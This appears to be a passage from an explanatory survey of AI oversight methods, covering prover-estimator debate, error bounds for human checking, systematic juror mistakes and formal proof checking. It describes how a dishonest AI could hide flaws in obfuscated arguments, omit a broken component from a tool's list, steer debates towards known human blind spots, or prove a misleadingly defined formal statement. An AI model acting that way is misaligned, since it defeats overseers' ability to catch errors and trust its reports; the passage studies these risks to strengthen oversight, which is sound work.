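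Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, instead changed who has to find the flaw:

1. The prover divides its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each one a probability of being true.
3. The prover chooses one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two continue with that smaller claim, until they reach a question that a person can answer.

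If neither side can find a mistake, the prover loses. An estimator that suspects a hidden flaw can assign low probabilities to many of the prover's claims, and a prover that doesn't know where the flaw is can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using computation comparable to the prover's.

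An honest prover can also win, but only if it can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its parts. The agent's argument from 1,000 claims is unstable. Its conclusion is certain if every claim is certain, but could be definitely false if each claim is 99.9% likely, because exactly one claim, in an unknown place, could be wrong. A set of overlapping tests is more stable, since doubt about any one of them has little effect on the conclusion.

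When no stable argument supports a claim, the method rejects it even if it is true. This failure is safe, but a company might not accept it if many sound changes have only unstable arguments in their favour.

The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in how the main theorem of an earlier version defined stability. Replying to *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou ran the first full test of the method with trained language models, using long reading tasks with verifiable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions, yet they present the result as a case of misaligned incentives.

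### What a series of checks can guarantee

The formal results on debate mostly concern what the AI systems do. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, also allow for mistakes by the person doing the checking. In their September 2026 model, a person reviews a claim from a single AI through a series of small checks, and rejects the claim as soon as one fails. Two numbers describe each check:

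- q is the largest chance that a false claim passes the check when the person performs it correctly.
- c is the smallest chance that the person performs it correctly.

In the worst case, a check that the person gets wrong always lets a false claim through. A false claim therefore passes with a probability of at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

and passes n checks in a row with a probability of at most q̄ⁿ. This holds even if the AI adapts its answers to the person's questions. A true claim passes all n checks with a probability of at least cⁿ, assuming that the AI always supplies what the person needs. The table applies these formulas to ten checks.

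| q | c | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.3% | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 91% | 90% |

Careless checking mainly weakens the guarantee for true claims, since the person may wrongly reject them. Weak checks are the greater danger for false claims. In the last row, the overseer learns almost nothing from ten consecutive passes, even though the person hardly ever makes a mistake.

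An engineer could easily face the situation in that last row. Suppose 100 parts of the program use the login service and the change breaks one of them. Checking one part at random misses the fault 99% of the time. If the engineer performs 90% of checks correctly, they would need more than 300 random checks to bring the chance of accepting the change below 5%. Checking all 100 parts twice would take only 200 checks and would miss the fault about 1% of the time, if the engineer's mistakes are independent. Random checks save effort when any error is likely to show up in whichever part the overseer checks.

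Some mathematical answers can be checked without redoing the whole calculation. Zhang and colleagues compare two ways for a person to check the product of two matrices (rectangular tables of numbers). The person can redo the whole multiplication or run a quick random test five times. Each run misses a wrong product at most half the time. Under their assumed error rates, redoing the multiplication could let a wrong product through up to 6.2% of the time, because the task is long and people make mistakes. The five short tests reduce this upper limit to 3.3%, but they also lower the minimum rate at which correct products are accepted from 93.8% to 91.1%.

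The guarantee also holds only if the AI can't control what the person checks. In the login example, a search tool would have to list the 100 parts, because the agent could leave out the broken one. The engineer can follow up suspicious answers, but some checks must still be chosen at random from the full list. Nobody has yet measured q and c for real reviews of AI work. Zhang and colleagues stress that an average success rate would not be enough, since a system could present accurate information in a way that makes mistakes more likely.

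Unstructured questioning has no such guarantee. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers. On difficult science questions, Haiku accepted 15% of wrong first answers and 67% of right ones without asking for a change. On a harder exam, it accepted 32% of wrong answers and only 25% of right ones. The researchers suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check the hardest claims and challenged only what it partly understood.

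### When people make the same mistake every time

Debate reduces a large question to small ones that people can answer, so it depends on those answers being right. Asking several people can correct random mistakes. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the majority of five answers is wrong less than 1% of the time. But if everyone gets the same 10% of questions wrong, asking more people doesn't help, and a debater trained to win will learn to steer towards those questions.

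Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, distinguishes two ways debate can go wrong. A debate is a shortcut for a much longer process, in which people would answer every small question and combine the results. The first risk is that training might not produce the answer that process would give. The second is that, if people's judgements are biased, the full process could itself be unsafe, and even a perfect shortcut would reproduce its errors.

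Irving suggests that the rules of a debate might still tolerate some kinds of systematic error. One possible rule would let the critic overturn a small share of the human answers, say 1%, so that an argument wins only if it doesn't depend on any small set of them. But it is hard to decide which questions the 1% should be measured over. People may be right about 99% of the questions they normally face and wrong about most of the strange ones that trained debaters would ask them.

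Diverse juries could help when jurors' errors differ. Suppose three jurors each get 10% of questions wrong. If no two are wrong about the same question, the majority is always right. If they all make the same mistakes, their agreement only makes the errors harder to notice. Choosing people with different training and backgrounds should reduce the overlap, but it can't remove a mistake that a whole field shares.

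Voudouris and colleagues list other weaknesses in human supervision that more careful checking would not fix. People's judgements change with context, they reason poorly about what would have happened otherwise, and they disagree about values. A jury can reveal such a disagreement, but a majority vote doesn't show which side is right. Voudouris and colleagues therefore want cognitive and social scientists to study how people make judgements in alignment work, including when they audit AI systems.

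### Proofs that a machine can check

An overseer can verify some claims without having to be persuaded. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. If the agent supplies a formal proof that its code has a certain property, the engineer can run the checker and ignore the agent's description. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, q is close to zero, and c is close to one because the person only has to run a program. The checker also rejects obfuscated arguments, since it examines every step.

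The proof covers only the statement that someone wrote down. Zhang and colleagues warn that a formal statement may not match the claim it is meant to express. For example, the agent could prove that nobody can log in without a valid password, using a definition that counts expired passwords as valid. The proof would be correct, but the login service would still violate the company's security policy.

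An engineer can usually read the statement and its definitions much faster than the proof, so reading them is a better use of time than reading 1,400 lines of code. But engineers have to write the statement themselves or check it against what the company wants. If they accept the agent's account of why the statement is the right one, they are relying on an explanation again.
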